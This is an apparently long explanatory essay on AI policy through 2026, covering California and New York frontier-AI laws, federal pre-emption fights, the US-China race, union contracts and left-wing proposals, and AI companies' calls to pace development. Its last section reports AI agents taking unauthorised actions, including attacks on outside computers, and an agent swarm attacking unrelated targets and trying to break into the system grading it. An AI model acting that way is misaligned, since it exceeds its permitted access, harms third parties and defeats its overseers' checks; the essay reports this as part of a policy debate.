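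Small models can indeed be dangerous, but Biden's executive order had already shown one way to deal with them, by setting a threshold 1,000 times lower, at 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Newsom's point about settings makes more sense for hiring software than for a general model that could help someone design a virus, because such a model is dangerous however its paying customers use it. Both objections were arguments for wider regulation than SB 1047, while most of the bill's opponents wanted less.

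Newsom also worried about burdening California's companies in the global AI race, according to Michigan Public (2024). Wiener replied that the developers now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" (quoted in Legal Dive). In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz writes that the bill mostly asked companies to have a safety policy, publish it and follow it, a description that better fits the law that came next.

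### What passed instead

Newsom had asked a group of academics, including Li, to study the risks. He signed SB 53, also by Wiener, exactly a year after the veto. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois has since followed with SB 315.

| Law | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly outside audit, no release at unreasonable risk |
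| California's SB 53 (2026) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties on those with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act (2027) | Large developers, defined much as in California | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (2025) | All such models, with the heaviest duties above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model and its training data; for the largest, also test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents and prevent theft |

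SB 53 doesn't require a company's safety plan to be good. A company may weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so in February 2026 Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without breaking the law. According to another California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. New York's legislature had passed a ban on releases with an unreasonable risk, like the one in SB 1047, but Hochul negotiated its removal.

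The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation, or 0.005 percent of a year's sales for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Since August 2026, the EU has been able to fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of annual revenue, which would be $600 million for the same company. But the EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until December 2027, and its rules for AI built into regulated products until August 2028, according to a July 2026 report in The National Law Review.

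### Acceleration as federal policy

In Washington, opponents of such laws took office in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day, ending its reporting requirements. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He promised that American AI would stay ahead, be free of excessive regulation and ideological bias, and create jobs for American workers. He also suspected established companies of asking for safety rules that suited them. The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, which China signed.

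In July 2025 the administration followed with its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which contained more than 90 measures. The administration promised faster permits for data centres, support for models that anyone can download, and a review of earlier Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigations that might burden AI. It also told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding funding.

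The plan was less hostile to safety than Vance's speech. It called for federal tests of frontier models for cyber and biological dangers, research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Andreessen had put "existential risk" on his list of enemies, but officials in the same political camp kept several tests and safeguards that safety researchers wanted, justifying them on national security grounds.

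### One rule or fifty

The administration also wanted federal pre-emption, a national rule that would override state laws. Congress was reluctant, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill.

Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a statement that federal regulation already overrides state AI laws that conflict with it. No court had ruled on any of this by late November, but the pressure had some effect. Colorado replaced its broad 2024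 AI Act with a weaker law about notices after Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued.

Some of the resistance came from Republicans. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative, proposed a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The White House called the bill "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026), and it died in the state senate. Four months later Fiefia defeated a sitting Republican senator in the primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, though many things besides AI affect a primary.

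In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a House draft that would have suspended state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The next month they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covered developers training models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would have stopped states from adding requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, but states could still have protected minors and regulated businesses that use AI.

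In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Trahan proposed that the federal law override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Democrats will be well short of the two-thirds needed to overcome a veto. As of early December 2026, there is still no federal statute.

Matt Schruers, who heads a trade group for technology companies, argued for a single federal rule at a debate covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He said that states define AI products differently, and that some require online services to check users' ages but restrict the data they need to do so. He added that small companies suffer most and that some may leave a state. Fiefia answered that states act because Congress hasn't, and that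 they can try different approaches. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and fraud, deepfakes and children's safety to the states. His Utah bill dealt partly with catastrophic risks, so he presumably wants states to stay out of that area only once Congress has acted.

Companies can comply with differing rules much more easily than with contradictory ones. A developer that must report an incident to California within 15 days and to New York within 72 hours can send both states the same report within 72 hours. But a company cannot obey both a rule that requires it to check users' ages and one that bars it from collecting the data needed to do so. Schruers's best examples of contradictory rules come from online safety, while the frontier laws look much alike so far.

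His group also estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on the group's assumption that AI would be adopted faster. If state laws barely affect adoption, the saving is closer to $39 billion.

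A national law makes most sense where one state's lax rules endanger other states, as they would if a model built in Texas helped someone attack a hospital in Ohio. This supports a strong federal law, but not a freeze on state laws with nothing to replace them, which would leave the hospital no safer.

### Would rules lose the race?

Opponents of regulation at both levels rely on the argument about competition with China. They argue that the country that leads in AI will gain a decisive military and economic advantage, that safety rules would make America lose its lead, and that Beijing would not accept similar limits.

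America leads China in AI models. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. In September the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index of general ability, while the Chinese company Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, its best downloadable model. Xiaomi chose that comparison itself, and such scores only roughly indicate how useful a model would be to an army.

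The lead in chips seems larger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). He also called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Such a lead matters if defenders need better models than attackers have, or if AI begins to speed up its own development and a gap of a few months grows to years. It matters less for ordinary economic growth, because companies everywhere can use slightly older models, which are often much cheaper. It also doesn't protect against an American system that its developers can't control. A lead improves safety only if the country is willing to use some of it for testing, as Bostrom suggests.

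How much a rule would shrink the American lead depends on what it does. If every new American model had to wait two months for tests while its developer went on building the next one, a seven-month lead in released models would shrink to five months and stay there. A rule that slowed research would shrink the lead further each year. The seven-month lead would last just under six years if American progress slowed by a tenth and Chinese progress didn't, and 14 months if American progress slowed by half. SB 53 neither delays releases nor slows research, since writing a safety plan and reporting accidents takes some staff but no research time. SB 1047's rule on model theft would even have protected the lead.

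Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to register public chatbots with the authorities and pass a security review that includes checks on political content. DeepSeek and Xiaomi have come close to the frontier of AI development despite these rules.

Chip sales may affect America's lead over China far more than safety law does, and the Trump administration has been relaxed about them. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers, and by May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, as Lau and colleagues report. If each chip matched an H100, together they could carry out about 140 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each over six months. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia later stopped H200 shipments to China. Trump defends such sales by arguing that China will otherwise make its own chips. That may be right in the long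 run, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that requiring incident reports would endanger America's lead.

The evidence on whether Beijing would reciprocate is mixed. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the channel. It also quotes Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, who thought a treaty resembling arms control was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

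The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), Trump warned at the meeting that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control. The next day Trump announced that the two would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details.

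Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would check that the other is complying.

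This weakens the claim that Beijing refuses to talk, since in Paris and in Shenzhen the objections to international rules came from Washington. It doesn't prove that China would honour a burdensome limit, and a government that trails has an obvious interest in asking the leader to be careful. Reciprocity matters a great deal for a halt like MIRI's but little for safety plans and incident reports, which are so little burden that a country could reasonably adopt them alone.

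### Productive forces in Beijing

Chinese officials use Marxist theory mainly to explain why the country should develop AI quickly, and Xi's concern about control doesn't come from Marx's analysis of machines. In an 1859 preface, Marx argued that a society's productive forces, meaning its tools, skills and science, grow until its relations of production, meaning who owns and controls production, hold them back. Revolution then changes the relations. The Chinese Communist Party holds that China had its revolution in 1949 but was still poor, so the country's task is to build its productive forces under the party's rule.

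Deng Xiaoping called science and technology the primary productive force in 1988. Xi has spoken since 2023 of "new quality productive forces", with AI among the most important. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The government expects a leap in productive forces and deep changes in the relations of production.

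China's programme has something in common with left accelerationism, but it emphasises output, national strength and new industries, while Srnicek and Williams wanted automation to free people from work. Dyer-Witheford, who also draws on Marx, wants workers to refuse the technology now.

Marxist disagreement over AI is about ownership. A Marxist who believes that the workers' party already rules has little reason to fear AI, while one who believes capitalists are in charge has good reason to. China is hard to classify because Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek are private companies. Their employees sell their labour for a wage, as the factory workers Marx described did, and a company that replaces them keeps the savings. A party theorist would answer that the state controls the land and the largest banks and can direct private firms. Whether it uses that power for the workers depends on Chinese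 politics, and Marx's theory can't settle that in advance.

### African governments

Many governments have no frontier AI developers to slow down or speed up. To study how African governments present AI, Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, read 35 speeches and statements from ten countries and the African Union, and the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. They rated how strongly each document emphasised development and safety.

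All 14 strategies scored high on development. Only Nigeria's and Morocco's scored high on safety, while those of Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania scored low. When governments discussed risk, they meant disinformation, biased algorithms, privacy or lost jobs. They said little about the concentration of power in a few companies or about systems that escape human control. Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said that "our slumber worries me more than AI".

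Iluobe and Selvan only partly accept the explanation that safety is a luxury for governments short of schools and power stations. They argue that disinformation and surveillance already harm people in Africa, and that today's choices of suppliers and infrastructure will be hard to reverse. They also describe the trade-off between innovation and safety as largely artificial.

The ratings are Iluobe and Selvan's own judgements, and they can vary with the kind of document. Ethiopia scores medium to high on safety in its strategy but low in its speeches. The two researchers did not rate strategies from other continents, so their results can't show that African governments are unusual, and they don't claim this. Putting development first may be sensible for countries that produce less than 0.5 percent of the world's machine-learning output. A pause in Nairobi would not delay superintelligence,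 while a system that helps diagnose tuberculosis could save lives there now. These governments could influence the terms on which foreign companies supply them and the international rules on AI safety, though only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

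## Jobs, ownership and the left's demands, 2023 to 2026

California's and New York's frontier AI laws deal with disasters and do not stop employers from replacing their staff with AI. American workers won their first well-known limits on that practice by going on strike. The Writers Guild of America, the union for film and television writers, stopped work for 148 days in 2023, and AI was one of the main disputes.

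### What unions have won

The writers worried partly about fees. A writer usually earns more for a first draft than for rewriting someone else's, so a studio could have had a chatbot produce a bad script and hired a writer at the lower rate to fix it. Under the 2023 contract, AI output doesn't count as a writer's work or as source material, so whoever reworks it gets the pay and credit of a first writer. Studios must also disclose any AI-generated text they give writers, and they can't force writers to use AI tools. Studios may still use AI, but it saves them much less.

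Work in Hollywood shrank after the strike, which no contract could prevent, and when the writers bargained again in 2026, their first priority was rescuing their health fund. TheWrap's *WGA Members Overwhelmingly Vote to Ratify New Studio Deal With 90.4% Approval* (2026) describes a four-year deal that adds $321 million to the fund. The deal keeps the 2023 rules on AI and adds one. According to The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026), a studio that licenses writers' work to train commercial AI must notify the union, which can ask to discuss payment, but the studio doesn't have to agree to pay. The guild's staff were on strike against it at the time, partly over AI.

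Actors, who struck for 118 days in 2023, also ratified a new contract in June 2026. ABC News' *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) reports that union leaders say it protects actors against synthetic performers. The Culinary Union in Las Vegas instead negotiated compensation in its 2023 contracts, which give casino workers who lose their jobs to technology $2,000 for each year they have worked. Someone with ten years' service would get $20,000, which the employer would recover in saved wages within about half a year.

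Only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. Union contracts also mainly protect people who already have jobs, while the clearest sign of trouble so far is among young people looking for their first job.

### The evidence on jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP, covering firms that employ between 3.5 and 5 million people. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could do their tasks. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, up from a gap of 15 percent a year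 earlier.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent. Firms mostly cut back on hiring young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses were largest in jobs where people use AI to do a task outright, while employment was flat or rising in jobs where people mostly use it for help with their own work.

Young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI did 17.9 percentage points worse than those in the least exposed fifth, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It fell to 9.1 points when they adjusted for the share of people in each occupation who had been to college. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8 points, small enough for chance to explain. Exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, so a bad market for graduates could look like an effect of AI. But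 if AI is best at what people learn in college, adjusting for education also removes part of its real effect. The gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, offer a different explanation, that working from home makes beginners harder to supervise and train. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely ones people can do from home. Taken separately, remote work and AI exposure each predict a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires between low-exposure and high-exposure jobs. When they estimated both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

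Some occupations help to separate the effects of remote work from those of AI. Junior hiring has been weak for lawyers, who often work remotely but are less exposed to AI, according to The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame* (2026). It has held up better for receptionists, who are highly exposed to AI but work on site. Junior hiring also began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released.

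Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own data on remote work, and the gap fell only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. Lambert and Schindler compare junior with senior hires and stop in 2025, while the payroll study counts employees up to mid-2026. Remote work may well have started the decline, and AI may have deepened it since. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work turned routine office tasks into separate pieces that a machine could read. This resembles Pasquinelli's account, in which employers divide up work before engineers automate it.

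Other research finds little or no effect on jobs. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites Fairlie and Wu, along with the OECD, as seeing no distinct fall in junior hiring, or no rise in unemployment, since language models arrived. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Humlum and Vestergaard linked Danish surveys of chatbot use to official records and found almost no effect on earnings or hours. Even *Class of 2026* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to American unions, concludes that AI probably isn't driving the weak market for young workers, noting that unemployment has also risen among young people who didn't go to college, whose jobs are less exposed to AI.

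Job counts can't settle whether automation serves owners, because they don't show who receives the savings. To answer that, researchers would have to follow profits, prices and wages at the firms that adopt AI. The payroll figures also don't quite fit Braverman's argument. He expected employers to replace expensive skilled workers with cheap ones, but the cheapest workers seem to be losing out. His point about managers collecting workers' knowledge fits better, because young people's jobs have declined most where that knowledge is already in textbooks and procedures.

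If remote work is the main cause of the loss of junior jobs, limits on AI won't bring those jobs back, and firms would help beginners more by having someone in the office to train them.

### Sanders's ban and his wealth fund

In October 2025, Sanders's Senate committee staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. They based the estimate on asking ChatGPT which jobs it could do, a much weaker method than counting employees. Sanders's proposals since then have gone beyond jobs.

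In September 2026 he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, presented the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that companies would need a federal charter and approval for each advanced model before release. They would have to open their systems, staff and buildings to regulators. Executives who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the government could make a company surrender its technology to be destroyed. Casar says the bill would also stop AI from building AI.

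The strongest objection is the power this would give to whoever runs the department. The president would choose its head, and the current president opposes most AI regulation. He could fill the department with industry allies, who could end the pause with weak rules. A later president could grant charters to friends and refuse them to critics. The definition also matters because of the penalties. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes a summary that covers any system able to "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. A prosecutor might argue that some models already on sale do that, although Casar promises that nobody will take ChatGPT away.

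The published outline of that bill does not change who owns the companies. Sanders deals with ownership in a separate bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the public a stake in the largest AI firms. He estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could pay every American $1,000, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982.

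Paying $1,000 to each of 340 million people would take $340 billion, or about 5 percent of the fund. Doing so every year would require the companies to produce a lot of cash, and some of them still lose money.

Critics say the tax behind the fund would drive away investment. A tax truly imposed only once would not affect existing data centres, but investors would expect another. Someone who puts $100 into a project that returns $130 would be left with $65 if the government again took half, so she wouldn't invest. Sanders could answer that owners of a dominant model earn far more than they need to keep investing. That is plausible if the profits are rent, but less so while rivals are only a few months behind.

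### Data centres

Data centres give the left bargaining power because AI companies can't grow without them. Sanders introduced a moratorium bill in March 2026, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, brought it to the House in June. The bill would stop companies from building or expanding data centres that are used for large-scale AI development or draw more than 20 megawatts. Building could resume only after Congress required government approval of AI products, protected workers from displacement, kept electricity bills from rising and gave communities a say. New sites would get no subsidies and would have to follow union standards.

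A freeze would also benefit the companies the left most distrusts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already own huge data centres, and if nobody could build more, they could charge more for the use of those they have. Developers could also build abroad, where American unions and voters have no influence. Supporters can reply that the most advanced chips are still under American export controls, but those controls have been loose lately.

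Congress has preferred a narrower remedy for electricity bills. When a utility builds new lines and power stations for a data centre, it may spread the cost over all its customers. The Ratepayer Protection Act, which the House passed by 417 votes to 3 in September, would require state regulators to consider, but not to adopt, charging sites above 100 megawatts the full cost of serving them (Financial Express, *Trump's 'next oil' boom targeted in new US bill*, 2026). If every state adopted the charge, it would remove one popular complaint against data centres but would not address the left's questions about jobs and ownership.

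### Public and cooperative ownership

A wealth fund would leave private managers in charge. Some on the left instead want public bodies to build and run the models, which would let them charge what the service costs and choose projects that don't make a profit. The first steps have been small. SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster in California. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model whose training data and methods anyone can inspect, though it is well behind the best commercial models.

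State control is also a serious worry, because a government that owns the assistant people ask about their health, debts and the next election could read the questions and slant the answers. Spreading ownership among universities, cities and public broadcasters would reduce that danger. But a frontier model costs so much that only a national government, or several together, could easily pay for it, so the projects best able to compete would also be the most centralised. A government that nationalised an existing company would get the buildings and chips, but the engineers could leave for a rival.

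The effect of a cooperative depends on which workers own it. If engineers owned an AI laboratory together, they would gain from selling software that replaces clerks, just as shareholders do. If the clerks in the invented office case owned their firms, they could buy the model, keep their wages and vote to work fewer hours. But a rival that dismissed its clerks could cut its prices, and a cooperative would have to match them while still paying everyone. It would need protected business, such as public contracts, or a law that held its rivals to the same hours.

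### Shorter hours

In March 2024 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would lower the standard American working week from 40 hours to 32 over four years without a cut in pay. Employers would owe overtime for any hours beyond that. To earn the same in 32 hours, a worker needs an hourly wage 25 percent higher. If AI lets her produce 25 percent more per hour, the employer's labor cost per unit of output stays the same and she gets an extra day off each week.

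Supporters also hope that shorter hours will spread work among more people, but this conflicts with the first argument. An office with 100 employees on a 40-hour week would need 125 to cover the same hours on a 32-hour week. If AI makes up the difference, the office hires nobody; otherwise it hires 25 people and its wage bill rises by a quarter. The extra hiring would be common in nursing and other work where AI saves little time, and hospitals would have to find the money and the nurses.

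In a British trial in 2022, 61 companies tried a four-day week without cutting pay, and 56 said they would continue. They had volunteered, so it probably suited them better than most companies. Shorter hours could speed up automation, as the Factory Acts did.

### No bailout

On 29 October 2026 Casar and Maxine Waters, with 11 other House Democrats, introduced a resolution against rescuing AI companies that fail. It rules out emergency loans, capital injections and generous exit payments for executives, and instead calls for help for workers and pensioners, according to Townhall's *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (2026). Its drafters compare the borrowing behind data centres to the housing debts of 2008. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, plans a Senate version.

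The aim is to change what lenders do now. If they see a 10 percent chance each year that a data-centre company will fail and repay only half its debt, they expect to lose 5 percent a year and charge at least that much extra interest. If they think the government will repay them, they charge less, and the company borrows for projects that aren't worth building.

The resolution isn't binding, and a threat like this is hard to believe. On 29 September 2008 the House voted down the bank rescue, share prices fell steeply, and four days later the House passed a revised version. If failing AI companies put pension funds at risk, many of the resolution's supporters would face the same choice.

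Conservatives can support this demand more easily than the others. A column on the right-wing site Townhall, *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026), welcomes the resolution as a defence of free markets. It also warns that a government that owns part of a company will be reluctant to let it fail. The column was about OpenAI's offer of a 5 percent stake to the government, but the warning applies even more strongly to Sanders's fund.

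Some on the left think the government is already bailing out AI companies. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, call easier permits, government contracts and limits on legal liability a "covert" bailout. Contracts and protection from lawsuits do shift costs to the public. But faster permits also help companies that are in no danger of failing, and if every favourable rule counts as a bailout, no government could keep a promise to refuse bailouts.

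### Luddite refusal

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Many of them worked with machinery every day. In Nottinghamshire they mostly attacked the frames of employers who paid below the customary rates or made shoddy stockings, and often spared other employers' frames. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities at York hanged 17 men the following January. Marx wrote in *Capital* that workers needed time to learn to attack the way employers used machines rather than the machines themselves. Recent admirers, such as Gavin Mueller in *Breaking Things at Work* (2021), think the Luddites already understood the difference.

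Refusal of AI today is mostly peaceful. Writers insist on their right not to use it, and some artists alter their pictures with Nightshade, a program from the University of Chicago that corrupts the training of image generators. Refusal makes automation slower and more expensive, which gives workers time to bargain. Workers can also refuse without winning an election, which almost all of the left's other demands require.

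Refusing to use AI works only if enough people do it. A single illustrator who turns down AI may lose clients to one who doesn't, which is the same problem a careful AI company faces in a race. Refusal is also of little use to the people in the payroll study, because graduates who haven't been hired have no work to withhold.

### The quarrel inside the left

People who refuse AI often say it doesn't work. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow has called it a "word guessing program", and Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* finds similar descriptions in *The Nation*, *The New Republic* and other left-wing magazines. Transformer traces them to Emily Bender's work on "stochastic parrots". The article argues that the left has used a description of how models work to avoid asking what they can do, and has handed the debate about the future to the right. It compares this reasoning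 to the old conservative argument that carbon dioxide makes up too little of the air to matter.

The complaint about calling AI a word guesser is fair, because the label doesn't set a limit on what a system can do. How well a system predicts depends on what it has learned. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has pointed out that a program would have to follow the plot of a detective story to predict the murderer's name at the end. The comparison with climate denial goes too far, at least about jobs. Scientists can measure the warming, but economists with hundreds of millions of records still disagree about whether AI has reduced hiring.

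Doctorow argues that a boss may fire people because a salesman has persuaded him that AI can do their jobs, even when it can't. The remaining workers then spend their days correcting the AI and taking the blame for its mistakes. On this view, AI that can't do the job can harm workers as much as AI that can, and they need protection either way.

People can call AI a bubble without thinking it is useless. Casar sponsored a ban on superintelligence in September and a warning about collapsing AI companies in October. The two are consistent because investors can lose their money on a technology that works, as many did on British railways.

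Writers who take AI seriously disagree about what socialists should do with it. In *New Left Review* in 2025, the historian Aaron Benanav proposed an economy that pursues several goals at once, such as free time, good work and a healthy environment, instead of profit alone. Democratic bodies would weigh the goals and steer investment. Evgeny Morozov, the critic of technofeudalism, objected in "Socialism After AI" that the proposal treats technology as something people select once they know their values. He thinks people discover new abilities and wants by using a technology like AI, so a socialist economy would need room for many groups to experiment with it.

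Morozov has a point, since a town that asked its residents in 2021 what they wanted from a library would not have heard much about chatbots. His argument is close to Andreessen's praise of the market as a means of discovery, except that Morozov does not rely on the market. But chips and electricity are scarce, so somebody would still have to decide which experiments got them, which is the question Benanav set out to answer.

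### Where the left and safety advocates part

The left and the cautious camp agree most about a pause. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Sanders's superintelligence bill on safety grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). One of them, the DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, thinks the most likely outcome of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

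Sanders's two pauses would end on different terms. Under the superintelligence bill, work on advanced AI could resume once the department had its rules in place, and companies could then sell their own models if the department approved them as safe, whatever the effect on jobs. The data-centre moratorium would stay in force until Congress had also dealt with jobs and electricity bills. A public laboratory that trained a superintelligence and shared the proceeds equally would meet many socialist demands, but it would break the ban.

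Sanders's bill to prohibit some AI systems could reduce the value of the wealth fund he proposed in another bill. Investors value AI companies highly partly because they expect much more capable systems, including the kind he wants to prohibit. If the ban passed and investors took it seriously, the companies' shares would probably fall, and so would the value of the fund that was supposed to pay every American $1,000.

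## AI companies call for a slower pace, 2026

In the months before Sanders presented his ban on superintelligence, some people it would bind had begun to ask for restraint. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that Claude, the company's AI model, now produced more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic adopted. Fortune (2026) reported their warning that recursive self-improvement could arrive before most institutions were ready for it. Favaro and Clark raised the possibility of a joint, verifiable pause by the leading developers.

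Such a bargain may be illegal, because American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. The companies may therefore have needed the government's help to slow down together, even if all of them wanted to.

### The letter and the resignation

During the summer of 2026, AI agents at several companies took unauthorised actions, including attacks on other organisations' computers. On 28 July employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 people eventually signed it, according to Fist and Khan in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* Nearly half of the first 1,134 signatories worked at Anthropic. Company leaders also signed, including Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's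 chief scientist.

The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026) and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing AI, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune suggested that the careful wording might reflect the politics of the moment. The Trump administration opposed slowing AI down, but it had spent two months restricting new models itself. Anthropic had withdrawn two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of another.

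Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that what Anthropic and OpenAI were competing to develop "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate*. Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but said Coxon was criticising the speed of the whole industry and called Anthropic a "most responsible player".

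### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) on 12 September and gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. Since about the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. One of the summer's incidents had also alarmed him. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that graded them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

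He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access like an employee's, so that they can check whether it does what it promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

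Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The other steps depended on rivals and governments. Amodei wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips in the meantime.

He said explicitly that pacing doesn't mean halting training. He also thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Studying them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models, he argued, can lie, cheat and act on their own, so studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This argument resembles Bostrom's case for a late pause and is open to MIRI's objection that developers may stop too late.

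### The replies

Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new abilities from the public, according to the same magazine's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's main worry, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support, although Pichai, his superior at Google, opposes a slowdown.

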